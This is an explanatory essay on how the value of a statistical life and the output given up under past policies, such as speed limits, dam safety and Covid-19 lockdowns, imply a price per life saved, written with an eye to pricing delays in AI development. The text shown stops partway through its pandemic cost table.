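# What societies have paid in lost growth to reduce catastrophe risk, and what it implies for delaying AI

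## Background: how a risk to life gets a price

An AI delay is a policy that makes more capable AI arrive later, through a pause, a speed limit or a ban on some kinds of system. Its cost is forgone growth, the output the economy would otherwise have produced, and it may lower the chance of a catastrophe. Governments have made similar trades before, in pandemics, climate policy and nuclear power regulation. Can we learn from those episodes how much income is worth giving up to reduce risk by a given amount?

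People are asking this question now because some researchers and legislators want to slow AI down, while its developers promise large gains in income and medicine. The two sides have no agreed way to weigh the risks against those gains. Precedents seem to offer one, and the economist Charles Jones has compared AI with Covid-19.

### The value of a statistical life

The usual unit for such comparisons is the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the amount people or governments will pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. In a town of 10,000 people who each have a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year from a pollutant, the pollutant will kill one person on average. If each resident would pay $1,000 to remove it, the town would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so its VSL is $10 million. Dividing one resident's $1,000 by the risk reduction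 of 0.0001 gives the same figure.

Nobody in the town has put a price on a known person's life. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses nearly the same example (100,000 people, $100 each) and adds that the result does not estimate what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. A rescue party may therefore spend far more than $10 million on one trapped miner, and that spending would be consistent with the figure.

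The VSL is a rate that holds for small risks. At $10 million, removing a 1-in-100 risk of death would be worth $100,000 to each resident, and removing a 1-in-2 risk would be worth $5 million, which is more than most households own. People can't pay more than they have, so as the risk grows, their willingness to pay must eventually fall below what the rate implies, although the compensation they would demand for accepting the risk has no such limit. The limit on willingness to pay rarely matters when regulating food additives, but it matters for AI, where some of the risks under discussion are several per cent or more.

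Many estimates of the VSL come from wages. Dangerous jobs tend to pay a little more than safe jobs that need the same skill, and a statistician can estimate the difference by comparing thousands of workers while holding education, region and industry constant. If an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death per year goes with an extra $1,000 of pay, the workers have in effect accepted $10 million per expected death. These estimates can be wrong because workers may not know the risks or may have no other offer. Dangerous employers can also differ from safe ones in ways that the statistician hasn't held constant and that lower pay. For example, Otway and Cohen (1975) pointed out in *Revealed Preferences* that larger American coal mines in the 1960s generally paid more than small ones and also had fewer accidents.

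Surveys get round this by asking people what they would pay. *Measuring the Monetary Value of Lifesaving Programs* describes an ideal version in which a public agency tells every household how a programme would affect the safety of its members and of the people they care about. Each household sends back a ballot stating the most it would pay, and the benefit of the programme is the sum of these amounts. The answers can reflect things that a wage study misses, such as dread of a particular kind of death or worry about a neighbour's children. But respondents don't have to pay the amounts they state, and few people have a settled view on the difference between a risk of 1 in 10,000 and one of 2 in 10,000.

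### Official values

*HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) puts the VSL at $14.1 million, with a low estimate of $6.6 million and a high estimate of $21.5 million. The US Department of Health and Human Services started from a central figure of $9.0 million in 2013 dollars, the midpoint of a range from a review of the research, and has since raised it by about 55 per cent to keep up with prices and real incomes. It assumes the VSL will keep growing in step with real earnings, so it values a death avoided in 2035 at $15.6 million. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) uses a similar adjustment and now gives $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. EPA (2024) gives $10.7 million in 2022 dollars, with a standard deviation of $7.2 million, and acknowledges that its data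 are old and may reflect outdated preferences.

Other rich countries use much lower numbers. Australia's Office of Impact Analysis told government departments in 2024 to use A$5.7 million (less than US$4 million). Australians are not much poorer than Americans, so most of the gap probably reflects which studies each government chose. A policy that costs US$8 million per death avoided would pass a cost-benefit test in the United States but not in Australia. It would also fail the US test if the health department's low estimate were used.

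Official values of the VSL also change with politics. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates household goods in the United States, issued guidance on the VSL in 2024, after a draft that set the value for children at twice that for adults. In February 2026 it withdrew the guidance and returned to its earlier method, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). EPA has gone further and stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of its air pollution rules. For example, it proposed relaxing controls on plants that sterilise goods with ethylene oxide, a carcinogen, and estimated the industry's savings but declined to quantify the harm to health, according to Issues in Science and Technology (2026). *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, from the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, calls the agency's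 arguments for no longer valuing these benefits unsupported. An analysis that counts the costs but not the deaths sets the VSL at zero in practice, whatever number is in the guidelines. An official value is therefore poor evidence of what a government actually pays for safety, and finding that out requires looking at its individual policies.

### Life-years, and why age matters

The VSL is the same for every death. The value of a statistical life-year is set per year of life gained, so saving a younger person counts for more. Kearsley calculates it by dividing the VSL of $14.1 million by the remaining life expectancy of the people in the underlying studies, after discounting. Those people are about 40 on average, and an American of 40 can expect to live 40.7 more years. Economists discount the future, so a year of life far off counts for less than next year. At a discount rate of 3 per cent,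 the 40.7 years count as 23.1, which gives about $611,000 per year of life. At 7 per cent, they count as 13.7, which gives $1.03 million.

Suppose a policy saves people who would otherwise have had eight years left to live. Under the VSL, each counts for $14.1 million, the same as anyone else. Under the life-year measure, eight years discounted at 3 per cent come to about seven, and seven times $611,000 is roughly $4.3 million. If the policy costs $8 million per death avoided, its benefits exceed its cost on the first measure but not on the second. A higher discount rate narrows the gap. At 7 per cent the same person counts for about $6 million, because the higher rate shrinks the 40-year-old's discounted remaining years by a much larger proportion than it shrinks eight years, which raises the value of each life-year.

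Analysts who use the life-year measure assume that people value a cut in risk in exact proportion to the years they have left, after discounting. That seems right when comparing a child with a man of 90, but old people may well pay as much as the middle-aged for the same small gain in safety, because they have fewer other uses left for their money. An analyst who applies one VSL at every age makes an equally strong assumption. Because Covid-19 killed mostly old people, the choice between the two methods can determine whether a restriction looks worth its cost.

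### Starr's attempt to read acceptable risk from the past

Economists distinguish between revealed preferences, which they infer from people's choices, and stated preferences, which people report when asked. Wage studies rely on revealed preferences and surveys on stated ones. Similarly, a revealed trade-off is the exchange between output and risk that an observer can infer from a whole society's actions.

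The engineer Chauncey Starr made the first attempt to find such a trade-off and apply it to a new technology. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, a 1969 article in *Science*, he assumed that society arrives at acceptable balances of benefit and harm by trial, error and correction. If so, the designer of a nuclear power station can use the accident statistics of old technologies to determine how much risk is acceptable.

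Starr used American data. For mining, he plotted accident rates against wages. For a wider set of activities, he estimated the risk of death per hour of exposure and compared it with a yearly benefit per person. He took the benefit of activities people chose, such as skiing or private flying, to be roughly what they spent on them. For those they mostly could not avoid, such as using electric power, he used the activity's contribution to their income. Some of these estimates were very rough. He credited electricity with about $1,000 per person, nearly a quarter of national output, by estimating how much output might be lost without it. Otway and Cohen started instead from the recorded output of the utility industries and got about $100.

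Starr concluded from the charts that the public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones, a finding risk researchers still quote. Hardly anyone would choose exposure to a dangerous AI system, so on this finding it would have to meet the stricter standard for involuntary risks, such as those from power stations. He also proposed that acceptable risk rises with about the third power of the benefit, "real or imagined", so an activity with twice the benefit could carry eight times the risk. And he suggested that people judge other risks against the death rate from disease, since driving and air travel had spread as their risks fell towards that rate. Even the risk from the Vietnam War, then under way, was close to that rate when averaged over society.

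The cube law fits Starr's own data poorly. Otway and Cohen subtracted $2.00 an hour from the mining figures, their estimate of what a coal miner earned for the work itself, to isolate the payment for danger. The relation between risk and benefit then became a straight line. For voluntary activities, the best fit was a power of 1.8. The curve for involuntary activities had only four points, and one of them, natural hazards, was placed arbitrarily because Starr had assigned it no benefit. Without that point, the fit gave a sixth power. Doubling the benefit would therefore justify 2, about 3.5, or 64 times the risk, depending on the data used. The fitted lines for voluntary and involuntary risks also cross, so no fixed factor of 1,000 separates them. Otway and Cohen did think that personal control plays an important part in which risks people accept, but they doubted that anyone could measure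 its effect from these data. A later, broader objection was that a past choice may not show what was acceptable at all.

Starr had nuclear power in mind. He counted four deaths a year, from all causes, for each million-kilowatt station that ran on conventional fuel. In January 1970 the geneticist Joshua Lederberg explained in a newspaper what would follow if society had accepted those four deaths in exchange for electricity. The analysis assumed that a nuclear accident would cause ten fatal cancers per million people, so one accident every two and a half years would kill no more people than a conventional station did. The plant's owners would insist on far fewer accidents, because a plant has to run for at least 30 years to earn back its cost. Financial losses would therefore set a stricter limit on the risk than deaths would. Lederberg thought these were the wrong questions. He wrote that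 nobody knew whether the fallout would cause five cancers or 500, and that the count left out fetal injury and genetic mutation.

Starr, then dean of engineering at UCLA, answered him in a letter in January 1970. He wrote that he had wanted to describe the historical balance, not to advocate nuclear power or lay down what society should value, and that deaths were only the first phase of what ought to be a fuller study. His readers were often less careful. By 1975, Otway and Cohen noted, people were citing his curves as something close to laws of human behaviour.

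### Ordinary, catastrophic and existential risk

Starr's premise of trial and error works best when the errors are small. Road accidents are an ordinary risk. They kill a few people at a time, and the yearly total is steady enough that a country can lower its speed limits and check the following year whether deaths have fallen. Catastrophe risk is the probability of an event that kills a large share of a population or does lasting damage on that scale. A country may face such an event once in a century, so it has little record to learn from. Existential risk is the probability of human extinction or an equally permanent loss, which nobody could correct afterward. Counting expected deaths hides these differences. A 1-in-10,000 chance of an event that kills all 340 million Americans amounts to 34,000 expected deaths, somewhat fewer than die on American roads in a year. At a VSL of $14.1 million,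 that many expected deaths are valued at about $480 billion, whichever risk they come from. That figure leaves out everyone who would have lived later. It also rests on the choices of workers and survey respondents weighing small risks to themselves, in a society that would carry on without them.

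## How to read a price from a past policy

In 1987 the US federal government allowed states to raise the speed limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 miles an hour. In the states that did so, drivers saved time and more people died. Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2004), in *Using mandated speed limits to measure the value of a statistical life*, found that speeds rose by about 2.5 miles an hour and that drivers in the 21 states with complete data saved about 125,000 hours for each extra death. At the average hourly wage, that time was worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars.

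That figure is an upper bound on the states' VSL, because states that chose the higher speed limit must have valued the time saved more than the lives lost. Their actual VSL may have been far lower, and the study's estimates of it were very imprecise. A safety policy gives a lower bound, because a government that knowingly pays $10 million per death avoided must value avoiding a death at $10 million or more.

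Any agency that regulates a danger makes such a trade, even if it refuses to put a value on life. *Federal Agency Valuations of Human Life* (1988), a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, pointed out that anyone can infer the value by dividing a rule's cost by the number of lives it would save. The same calculation works for pandemic restrictions, climate policy and nuclear safety rules, although their costs and effects are harder to estimate than those of a speed limit.

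### The steps and the formulas

1. Define the policy and its counterfactual, which is what would have happened without it. People and firms react to danger on their own, so the counterfactual is rarely that everyone would have carried on as before.
2. Estimate the growth forgone by subtracting output under the policy from output in the counterfactual.
3. Estimate the averted risk, which is the risk in the counterfactual minus the risk that remained under the policy.
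4. Divide the growth forgone by the averted risk.
5. Compare the result with the VSL.

If the averted risk is a number of expected deaths, the division gives an implied cost per life:

implied cost per life = growth forgone ÷ expected deaths avoided

For a single catastrophe that may never happen, it is often easier to start from its probability:

cost per percentage point = growth forgone ÷ percentage points of risk removed

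If the catastrophe would kill D people, removing one percentage point of its probability avoids 0.01 × D expected deaths. One price therefore converts into the other:

implied cost per life = cost per percentage point ÷ (0.01 × D)

Economists usually state the cost of a large policy as a share of a year's output. Let s be the cost per percentage point as a fraction of a year's output, y the output per person, and f the fraction of the population that the catastrophe would kill. The size of the population then cancels out:

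implied cost per life = 100 × s × y ÷ f

Suppose a country with output of $90,000 per person, roughly the American level, gives up 1 per cent of one year's output for each percentage point of catastrophe risk it removes. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the country pays $90,000 per expected life saved. If it would kill one person in a hundred, the country pays $9 million.

If we run the formula backwards from a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $14.1 million, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point is worth 157 per cent of a year's output. The VSL holds only for small risks, so that figure is more a reason for caution about the method than a price a country should pay.

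The comparison in step 5 also gives the break-even risk reduction, the smallest fall in the probability of catastrophe that makes a given cost worth paying:

break-even risk reduction = growth forgone ÷ (VSL × D)

Some analysts also test whether a rule is so expensive that it would cause more deaths by lowering incomes than it prevents, since poorer people tend to die sooner. Broughel compares the cost per life saved of several policies, including nine air pollution rules, with the cutoff above which this would happen. People spend only part of any extra income on health and safety, so the cutoff is well above the VSL. A policy can therefore pass this test and still cost more than its benefits are worth.

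### Choices that change the answer

Two careful analysts can follow these steps for the same policy and get very different prices, partly because forecasts change. Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020), in *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths*, calculated the most consumption that a utilitarian would give up to avoid the deaths from the virus. The answer was 41 per cent of a year's consumption with a death rate of 0.81 per cent, from one prominent projection, and 28 per cent with a death rate of 0.44 per cent, from a later study of antibodies in blood samples. The answer fell by less than the death rate did, as one would expect if people pay less per unit of risk when the risk is larger. An analyst who wants to know what a government was willing to pay should use the forecasts it had when it decided. Later results are better for judging whether the policy was worth its cost, but for a catastrophe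 that didn't happen, they may be only a revised forecast.

Average and marginal costs can also differ widely. Suppose a first set of restrictions costs $10 billion and avoids 4,000 deaths, and a second set costs another $10 billion and avoids 500. The average is about $4.4 million per life, but the second set costs $20 million per life, so it isn't worth its cost at a VSL of $14.1 million. In 1992 OMB, the White House budget office, published a table ranking 50 regulations by cost per life saved, but a single average for a rule doesn't show whether a weaker version would have saved nearly as many lives for half the money. A government deciding how strict to be, or how long to delay something, needs the marginal figure.

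The choice of whose lives to count matters most for risks that cross borders. Americans make up about 4 per cent of the world's population, so if a danger threatens everyone equally, counting lives worldwide cuts the price per life to about a twenty-fourth. The 2003 version of Circular A-4, OMB's instructions for analysing regulations, tells agencies to focus on US citizens and residents and to report effects abroad separately. The 2023 version took a global point of view in some cases, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The government rescinded that version in January 2025 and returned to the 2003 text. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, suggests treating the full worldwide benefit as an upper limit, because Americans would pay something to protect foreigners but less than to protect themselves. Costs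 should be counted for the same population as lives, so an analyst who counts lives worldwide should also include any output that other countries give up.

An analyst can divide a policy's cost by the life-years it saved instead of the deaths it prevented, as *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995) did for 587 American measures. Policies that mainly save old people then look more expensive. In *Do the Benefits of COVID-19 Policies Exceed the Costs?*, Robinson, Sullivan and Shogren (2021) concluded that the evidence on how the VSL changes with age is uncertain enough to affect whether a Covid policy's benefits exceed its costs. Reporting both the cost per death prevented and the cost per life-year saved is therefore safer.

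Discounting matters when a policy costs money now and prevents deaths later. At 3 per cent a year, a death 50 years away counts as 0.23 of a death today. At 7 per cent it counts as 0.034, which makes the implied cost per life saved almost seven times as large. The 2003 circular uses 7 per cent by default and allows lower rates in some cases. The British government uses 3.5 per cent. Cordes explains that 1.5 points of this reflect a plain preference for the present, and the other 2 reflect the expectation that people will be richer later.

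Over centuries, even moderate discount rates give results that many people find absurd. Viscusi quotes an illustration by the legal scholars Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling, in which a billion deaths 500 years from now matter less than one death today at a rate of 5 per cent. But if we discounted the money and not the deaths, putting off a policy by a year would always lower its cost per life, so it would never be the right time to act.

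Finally, a policy may have several benefits. Closing a coal plant lowers carbon emissions and also cleans the air. Analysts usually subtract the value of the other benefits from the cost before dividing by the number of deaths avoided. If a policy costs $10 billion, avoids 1,000 deaths and prevents $4 billion of crop damage, its net cost is $6 million per life. That figure depends on how accurately the analyst values the crop damage. An analyst who divides the whole $10 billion by the deaths avoided will overstate what the government paid for safety.

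### Three kinds of growth loss

A policy may cause a single bad year of growth or a loss that lasts much longer than the policy. *Assessing policies to tackle coronavirus*, a teaching article from the textbook publisher Pearson, mentions "scarring", in which workers lose skills and firms put off investment. To compare losses of different lengths, economists convert each to a present value, the sum of its yearly losses after discounting.

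Suppose an economy produces 100 this year and normally grows by 2 per cent a year, and the discount rate is 3 per cent. If a policy costs 4 per cent of this year's output and the economy then returns to its old path, the present value of the loss is 4.

Now suppose that a new technology would have raised growth to 6 per cent for ten years, starting next year, but the policy delays the start by a year. Output is 4 lower in the first year, and compounding widens the gap to 6.8 by the tenth. In the eleventh year, the delayed economy catches up completely because it is still growing fast, while the economy without the delay would have slowed down. The present value of the loss is 44. If the fast growth never ended, the delayed economy would stay 3.8 per cent smaller.

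A policy that permanently lowers growth from 2 to 1.9 per cent a year reduces output by only 0.1 per cent in the first year, which statisticians would struggle to detect. But output is 1 per cent lower after ten years and 9 per cent lower after a hundred. The present value of the loss over that century is 257 per cent of today's annual output.

| Loss to an economy of 100 | Present value at 3%, first 100 years | At 7%, first 100 years | At 3%, with no end date |
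|---|---|---|---|
| 4 per cent of one year's output | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ten-year growth spurt starts a year late | 44 | 36 | 44 |
| Growth of 1.9 instead of 2 per cent, permanently | 257 | 40 | 936 |

The late start costs almost as much as the slower growth at a discount rate of 7 per cent, but about a sixth as much at 3 per cent. Anyone who claims that a policy permanently lowers growth should therefore state the discount rate and time horizon, and have good evidence that the effect is permanent.

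### A worked example

An imaginary country has 10 million people and produces $80,000 per person, or $800 billion a year. Old dams stand above its capital, and their failure would kill 150,000 people. New dams will be ready in ten years. Without precautions, the old ones would have a 3.5 per cent chance of failing before then. The government orders the owners to keep the reservoirs half empty until the new dams are finished, so the country loses electricity and irrigation water.

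In the counterfactual, without the order, the owners would still have lowered the water a little for fear of lawsuits. That would have cut the risk to 3 per cent and cost the country $0.6 billion a year.

Under the order, output is $5.6 billion a year below what economists had forecast for an economy with full reservoirs. A recession abroad accounts for $2 billion of the shortfall, and the owners' own precautions would have caused another $0.6 billion even without the order. The remaining $3 billion a year is the cost of the order, or $30 billion over ten years.

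The order reduces the risk from 3 to 1 per cent, which avoids 3,000 expected deaths, or 1,500 per percentage point. The country pays $15 billion per percentage point, so it pays $10 million per life. The formula with output per person gives the same answer. $15 billion is 0.01875 of a year's output and the dams threaten 0.015 of the population, so the price per life is 100 × 0.01875 × $80,000 ÷ 0.015 = $10 million. Discounting wouldn't change this price, because the costs and the avoided deaths are spread evenly over the same ten years.

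If the country's VSL is $11 million, the order's benefit barely exceeds its cost. The break-even risk reduction is $30 billion ÷ ($11 million × 150,000), or about 1.8 percentage points. If the engineers were slightly too optimistic and the order reduced the risk by only 1.7 points, its cost would exceed its benefit.

### Two common errors

Dividing the $30 billion by the 3,000 expected deaths the order avoided gives a price of $10 million per life. Dividing it by all 4,500 deaths expected without the order gives $6.7 million, which is too low because the order left a 1 per cent chance of failure. The error is larger when a policy removes a small part of a large risk. If a policy cuts a risk from 10 to 9.5 per cent, dividing by the whole 10 per cent makes the policy look 20 times cheaper than it was.

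Another mistake is to count voluntary behaviour as a cost of the policy. Adding the $6 billion that the owners would have given up anyway raises the cost to $36 billion, or $12 million per life, and makes the order seem to fail. An analysis can cover all the precautions together, but it should then also count the deaths that the owners would have prevented. The combined response removed 2.5 points of risk and avoided 3,750 expected deaths, at $9.6 million each. The country paid that price for safety as a whole, so it doesn't measure what the government paid.

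Voluntary behaviour can also distort the estimate of lives saved. Pearson describes a study in which the economist David Miles and colleagues estimated how many lives the British lockdown saved in 2020. They took a forecast of 500,000 deaths without a lockdown and subtracted the 60,000 excess deaths that occurred, which gave 440,000 lives saved. They acknowledged that this was probably much too high, because people would have changed their behaviour without an order and some of the deaths may only have been postponed. Other researchers compared Britain with Sweden, which had lighter restrictions instead of a lockdown, and estimated that the British lockdown had saved about 20,000 lives. If the cost were the same, the price per life would be 22 times as high on the second estimate. But people who stay at home by choice also spend less in shops and restaurants. An analyst who credits the lockdown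 with saving fewer lives because people would have been cautious anyway should also attribute less of the lost output to it.

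## Pandemic restrictions: output lost, lives saved and the implied price

Covid-19 cost the United States nearly 4 per cent of a year's output and killed roughly 0.3 per cent of its people. Many other economies lost a similar share of output. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses the US figures as a benchmark for what a society gives up when facing a mortal danger, before modelling spending on AI safety. Jones puts American output at about $85,000 per person, so 4 per cent is $3,400 each. If that money had removed a 0.3 per cent risk of death, the price would have been about $1.1 million per life, less than a tenth of the $14.1 million at which the US health department values a statistical life.

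A price per life depends on how many deaths the restrictions prevented, but the 0.3 per cent counts people who died. The 4 per cent includes everything that shrank the economy that year, such as people staying out of restaurants because they were afraid. Jones himself writes that there is little sense that the 4 per cent was optimal, and that he doesn't want to dwell on the analogy.

### How much of the loss came from government orders

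Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, used phone location records to count customers' visits to 2.25 million American businesses in the spring of 2020. By the week of 12 April, visits had fallen by 60 per cent. Many shops would have emptied even without stay-at-home orders, because the virus was spreading and people were growing afraid just as governments issued them. A simple comparison of counties and weeks with and without an order attributes most of the fall to the orders, which overstates their effect.

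To separate the effect of the orders from that of fear, Goolsbee and Syverson compared businesses in the same commuting zone (the area within which people travel to work) but on opposite sides of a border. Moline and Rock Island, in Illinois, were under an order, while Davenport and Bettendorf, across the Mississippi in Iowa, were not. In other places the order began earlier on one side, as when Illinois acted on 20 March and Wisconsin the following week. People on both sides read the same news and faced much the same outbreak, so any difference in visits probably came from the order. Orders explained only about 7 percentage points of the 60-point fall in visits.

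The result was almost the same whether the neighbouring area never had an order or adopted one later. When governments lifted their orders, visits rose by about 5 per cent, so reopening didn't bring most customers back. In an update, Goolsbee and Syverson found effects of 7.7 per cent for the summer of 2020 and 8.9 per cent for the following autumn and winter. Customers had also shifted from crowded shops to quieter ones, and visits fell further where more people had died, as one would expect if fear was driving their behaviour.

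Denmark and Sweden allow a similar comparison between whole countries. Denmark closed much of its economy in March 2020, while Sweden relied mostly on advice. The University of Copenhagen's *Social distancing laws cause only small losses of economic activity* (2020) summarises work by Adam Sheridan and three colleagues, who compared spending in the two countries using transaction data from a large bank. Spending fell by about 25 per cent in Sweden and by 4 percentage points more in Denmark, so the shutdown accounted for about a seventh of the Danish fall. The Danish law mostly reduced spending by people at low risk from the virus. People at high risk cut their spending less than they would have without the law, apparently because fewer people around them were infected.

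Both studies may understate the effect of government policy. A comparison across a border misses effects that cross it, and an order in Illinois may well have alarmed people in Iowa. In a British survey taken on the day Boris Johnson announced the lockdown, people who answered after the announcement were more worried about the pandemic than those who answered before it. Some of what looks like private caution may therefore have been a response to policy. Gupta and colleagues attributed 60 per cent of the fall in American jobs to state distancing policies, although Goolsbee and Syverson point out that employment may have begun falling before the policies began. Visits are also an imperfect measure of output, because factories produce goods without customer visits and a household that shops half as often may buy twice as much each time.

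If orders caused the same share of the lost output as they did of the fall in visits, they cost about 0.47 per cent of GDP, or $400 of the $3,400 lost per person. This is best treated as a low estimate. The other $3,000 came from private caution, broken supply chains and lost trade, and much of that loss would have happened under any government.

### Schooling and public debt

GDP in 2020 also excludes losses that arrive later. Hall and colleagues mention that children kept at home may learn less, but they leave this out of their calculation. When a pupil misses half a year of mathematics, output doesn't fall at the time, but the pupil earns lower wages decades later. Because governments closed schools almost everywhere, the restrictions caused a larger share of this loss than of the loss from empty restaurants, although some parents would have kept their children at home anyway.

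The United States has about 55 million schoolchildren. If school closures lowered each child's lifetime earnings by 1 per cent, and those earnings have a present value of $1 million, the total loss would be $550 billion. That is about 2 per cent of a year's output, and four times the estimated effect of the orders on output in 2020. Both the 1 per cent and the $1 million are assumptions, but the calculation shows that an estimate that leaves out schooling may miss most of the cost.

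Governments borrowed heavily to replace incomes that households and firms had lost. Adding that borrowing to the lost output would count the same loss twice, because the money went to people who could then spend it. The calculation should instead include the damage from the taxes that eventually service the debt, since taxes discourage some work and investment. If a government borrows 10 per cent of GDP and each dollar of later tax wastes 20 cents, the extra cost is 2 per cent of GDP. The restrictions caused only part of that cost, because a frightened population would have needed support without them.

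### Lives saved by the whole response

Epidemic models produce the largest estimates of lives saved. In March 2020 a team at Imperial College London, led by Neil Ferguson, forecast deaths without any precautions. Hall and colleagues applied the team's death rates for each age group to the American population and assumed that three-quarters of people would catch the virus. They calculated that 0.81 per cent of the population, or some 2.7 million people, would die. For Britain, Ferguson's team forecast that the strictest measures could cut deaths from 410,000 to 5,600. Under more pessimistic assumptions about how fast the virus spread, a milder package would have cut them from 550,000 to 120,000.

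Yakusheva, van den Broek-Altenburg and colleagues (2022) made a simpler, retrospective estimate in *Lives saved and lost in the first six month*. They multiplied the US population of 330 million by the share that would have caught the virus before immunity stopped its spread (60 to 70 per cent) and by the share of infected people who die (0.53 to 0.82 per cent). This gave between 1.05 and 1.89 million deaths with no precautions. They subtracted the 183,050 deaths confirmed by the end of August 2020 and concluded that the response had saved between 866,350 and 1,711,150 lives.

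Yakusheva and colleagues credit public policy with saving all these lives. They compare the outcome with a country where nobody avoids crowded bars during an epidemic, but phone records show that people avoided them with or without an order. The same objection applies to a much-cited epidemic model by Flaxman and colleagues, who estimated that lockdowns had saved three million lives in Europe. Such estimates are better read as the combined effect of government action and private caution.

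They also leave open how many of the deaths were only postponed. Covid-19 eventually killed 1.3 million Americans, most of them after 2020. That is more than the 1.05 million who would have died without precautions, on the lowest estimate by Yakusheva and colleagues. It is possible that the precautions saved nobody, but much more likely that the model was wrong to assume the epidemic would end on its own by September, since new variants could reinfect people. Someone who avoided infection in April but died of it in December gained only eight months from the delay, while someone who avoided it until vaccines arrived gained a great deal.

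Sceptics have made errors of this kind too. In *COVID-19*, Joffe (2021), a physician, explained why he had stopped supporting lockdowns. He cited a median fatality rate of 0.23 per cent and thought that immunity might stop the virus once 20 to 40 per cent of people had caught it. Together, these figures imply 150,000 to 300,000 American deaths without precautions. The actual toll was at least four times as high, despite precautions.

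### Lives saved by the restrictions alone

Comparing places with strict and lenient rules requires no forecast. The Nordic countries look ideal for this because they are similar in culture, climate and health care. Norway, Sweden and Denmark each recorded their hundredth case between 4 and 9 March 2020, according to *The effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions on the demand for health care*. Sweden then had by far the lightest rules. *Coronavirus pandemic in the Nordic countries* reports that Sweden had the highest mortality in the region that year, while only Norway had a significant rise in unemployment.

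Sweden's lighter rules probably led to some more deaths, but comparing a handful of countries can't show how many. *Social Distancing Policies in the Coronavirus Battle* finds clearly higher death rates in Sweden than in Denmark, but concludes that it is difficult to determine the effect of laws as opposed to guidelines. Chance mattered a lot early on, because the virus was spreading in the Alps that winter and European regions with school holidays in late February had more skiers bringing it home.

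Herby, Jonung and Hanke (2024), in *Were COVID-19 lockdowns worth it?*, tried to overcome the problem of small samples with a meta-analysis, a statistical average of earlier studies. They screened 19,646 papers and kept 22. To qualify, a paper had to estimate the effect of compulsory measures on deaths by comparing changes over time in places with different rules. This excluded studies based on epidemic forecasts, including the Imperial College work.

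Eight of the papers used an Oxford University index of how strict each government's rules were. Herby and colleagues averaged these papers' estimates and found that the typical lockdown in the spring of 2020 reduced Covid deaths by 3.2 per cent, or about 4,000 deaths in the United States and 6,000 in Europe. They then combined separate estimates for school closures, business closures, mask mandates and other measures, and found a reduction of 10.7 per cent, or about 16,000 deaths in the United States and 23,000 in Europe.

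The 3.2 per cent depends a good deal on how Herby and colleagues averaged the eight estimates, which range from a 35 per cent fall in deaths to a 12 per cent rise. The median is a fall of 5.8 per cent, and the simple average is a fall of 8.9 per cent. Herby and colleagues gave more weight to papers that reported smaller margins of error, so three papers carry about three-quarters of the weight. This method is standard, but a small margin of error can also come from a statistical model that ignores some of the uncertainty.

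A more serious worry is that governments may have imposed the strictest rules where they expected the worst outbreaks. Lockdowns would then be associated with high death rates even if they worked. Herby and colleagues reply that governments mostly copied their neighbours. No European country with more than 100,000 people had recorded more than one Covid death per million when its rules became strict. This partly answers the objection, but governments could still have been reacting to rising infections or to news from Italy. In *A Reply to “Comment on ‘A Literature Meta-Analysis’”* (2023), Herby and colleagues answered a published comment on an earlier version of their meta-analysis.

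The 3.2 per cent estimate measures the effect of a typical lockdown beyond that of government recommendations alone. Herby and colleagues acknowledge that some restrictions may have been necessary to make people take the danger seriously, in which case the mildest lockdowns produced most of the effect. Their result is therefore compatible with government action as a whole having had a large effect, but it is much harder to reconcile with the view that the strictness of the rules was decisive.

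The official UK Covid-19 Inquiry takes nearly that view. Its announcement, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), rejects the criticism that the country's four governments were wrong to order a lockdown on 23 March 2020, because without it the growth in infections would have led to an unacceptable loss of life. The Inquiry also concluded that the lockdowns of 2020 and 2021 undoubtedly saved lives but became inevitable only because governments had acted too late. According to its report, a lockdown one week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48 per cent, or about 23,000.

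*Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) attributes that figure to Ferguson's team and reports Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson's criticism that the Inquiry had presented speculative modelling as fact. The statistics regulator also complained. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah replied for the Inquiry that the regulator was objecting to the degree of certainty in the summary and wasn't questioning the Inquiry's conclusions.

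Other critics compare the meta-analysis with the Inquiry's figure, although the two measure different things. A commentary in UnHerd (2025) contrasts the meta-analysis's 3 per cent with the Inquiry's 48 per cent and calls the larger number not credible. The IEA, a free-market think tank in London that published a book by Herby and colleagues, says that lockdowns prevented 1,700 deaths in England and Wales. The Inquiry's figure is for starting a lockdown a week sooner, whereas the meta-analysis estimates the average effect of lockdowns whenever they began and leaves out studies that look only at timing. Starting a week earlier roughly halves the deaths if infections double every week until a lockdown stops them, but the gain is much smaller if people were already becoming cautious and infections were slowing by themselves. The disagreement is therefore over what the British would have done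 in late March without an order.

For a government deciding when to act, the price of that one extra week matters more than the price of the whole lockdown. Suppose it had cut that week's British output by a fifth, or about £8.5 billion. If it had saved 23,000 lives, it would have cost about £370,000 per life. If it had saved only 1,700, the IEA's figure for the entire lockdown, it would have cost £5 million per life. An earlier lockdown might also have ended sooner, which would lower both figures.

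### The price per life

As in the dam example, the cost and the lives saved must come from the same response. With 330 million people producing $85,000 each, a 4 per cent loss comes to $1.12 trillion. This includes the cost of everything people and governments did and some losses that nobody chose, so it should be compared with the lives that the whole response saved. The cost of the orders alone, about $131 billion on Goolsbee and Syverson's figures, should be compared with estimates of the additional lives that compulsory measures saved.

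| Response and source of the estimate | Output lost | Deaths avoided | Implied cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response, if it had removed a 0.3% risk (Jones's benchmark) | 4% | 990,000 | $1.1 million |
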